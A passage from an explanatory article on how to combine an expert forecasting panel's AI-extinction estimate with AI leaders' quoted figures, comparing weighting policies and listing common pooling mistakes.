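| Policy | Estimate for 2100 |
|---|---|
| Almost no weight on informal numbers | about 5% |
| Leaders weighted about as much as the panel | 10.3% (log-odds) or 12.5% (linear) |
| Small weight, with leaders used mainly for evidence about capabilities | 6.4% to 8.6% |

Giving informal numbers almost no weight is right if they add no information that the panel lacks. That could be true, because LEAP's experts read the news and have heard what Amodei and Hinton think. It would also be true if reporters would have found somebody to say "20 percent" whatever the real risk. Giving the numbers so little weight is wrong if people who work with unreleased models know something important that panelists don't, or if panelists dismissed the warnings too quickly. Anyone who does so because they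 think no probability of extinction can be justified should, to be consistent, also distrust the panel's 5 percent.

Giving the leaders as much weight as the panel requires more assumptions. Either the panelists' errors must be about as closely correlated as the leaders', or the leaders must be better judges individually. The leaders' figure must also refer to the same event as the panel's, because at this weight an error in the assumed 20 percent carries over almost in full to the result. Someone who thinks that long experience of trying to make AI systems safe is the best available guide to whether anyone will succeed could reasonably accept these assumptions, although no track record yet supports them.

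The third policy treats the leaders as better than the panel at judging the pace of AI, but as only one source among several on its danger. The leaders mostly expect rapid progress, so their 20 percent should be compared with the panel's 10 percent for that scenario. Log-odds pooling with a 10 percent weight on the leaders gives 10.8 percent. Combining that with the panel's 2 percent for slow progress gives 6.4 percent if rapid progress has a 50 percent chance, and 8.6 percent if it has a 75 percent chance. This policy is right if panels have mainly underestimated the pace of progress. If they have also underestimated how dangerous very capable systems are, the result is too low, because it still rests almost entirely on the panel's view of that danger.

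Policies that give similar estimates can respond differently to new evidence. Plain linear pooling with a quarter of the weight on the leaders gives 8.75 percent, nearly the same as the third policy's upper figure. If AI progress stalled for the next two years, the chance of rapid progress would fall under the third policy, and its estimate would drop toward 2 percent. The plain pooling estimate would stay the same until the leaders or the panel published new numbers.

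### Common mistakes

Most mistakes in combining estimates are visible in the result. The examples use the same 5 and 20 percent unless otherwise stated.

| Mistake | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each quotation as a separate source | Ten leaders and one panel, all weighted equally, give 17.8% by log-odds pooling | The estimate rises every time a reporter quotes another worried person |
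| Mixing deadlines | Averaging Christiano's implied 7.5% over three years with LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 gives 3.9%, but using LEAP alone for 2050 gives 2% | The risk falls as the deadline moves later |
| Mixing means and medians | On ESPAI's 100-year question, the mean is 14.4% and the median is 5% | Switching the statistic moves the estimate further than giving the leaders half the weight |
| Multiplying odds as if the starting point were 50% | 5% and 20% combine into 1.3% | The result is lower than both of the estimates that went into it |
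| Counting the pace of AI twice | Raising the panel's figure to 8% for rapid progress, then giving the leaders' 20% a quarter of the weight, gives 10.2% | Pooling the two rapid-progress figures first, with the same weight, gives only 9.5% |
| Reporting too many digits | "7.2%" | A small change in the weight changes the last digit |

Choosing the weight after seeing the answer is harder to spot. A forecaster who feels that the risk is 8 percent can get that figure from log-odds pooling by giving the leaders a weight of 32 percent, and can probably find reasons for that weight. One check is to imagine that the same leaders, with the same knowledge and motives, had said 1 percent. A weight of 25 percent would then lower the panel's 5 percent to 3.4 percent. If the forecaster would reject that change but accept the rise to 7.2 percent that the same weight gives with the leaders' actual figure,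 the weight depends on what the leaders said and needs to be reset.
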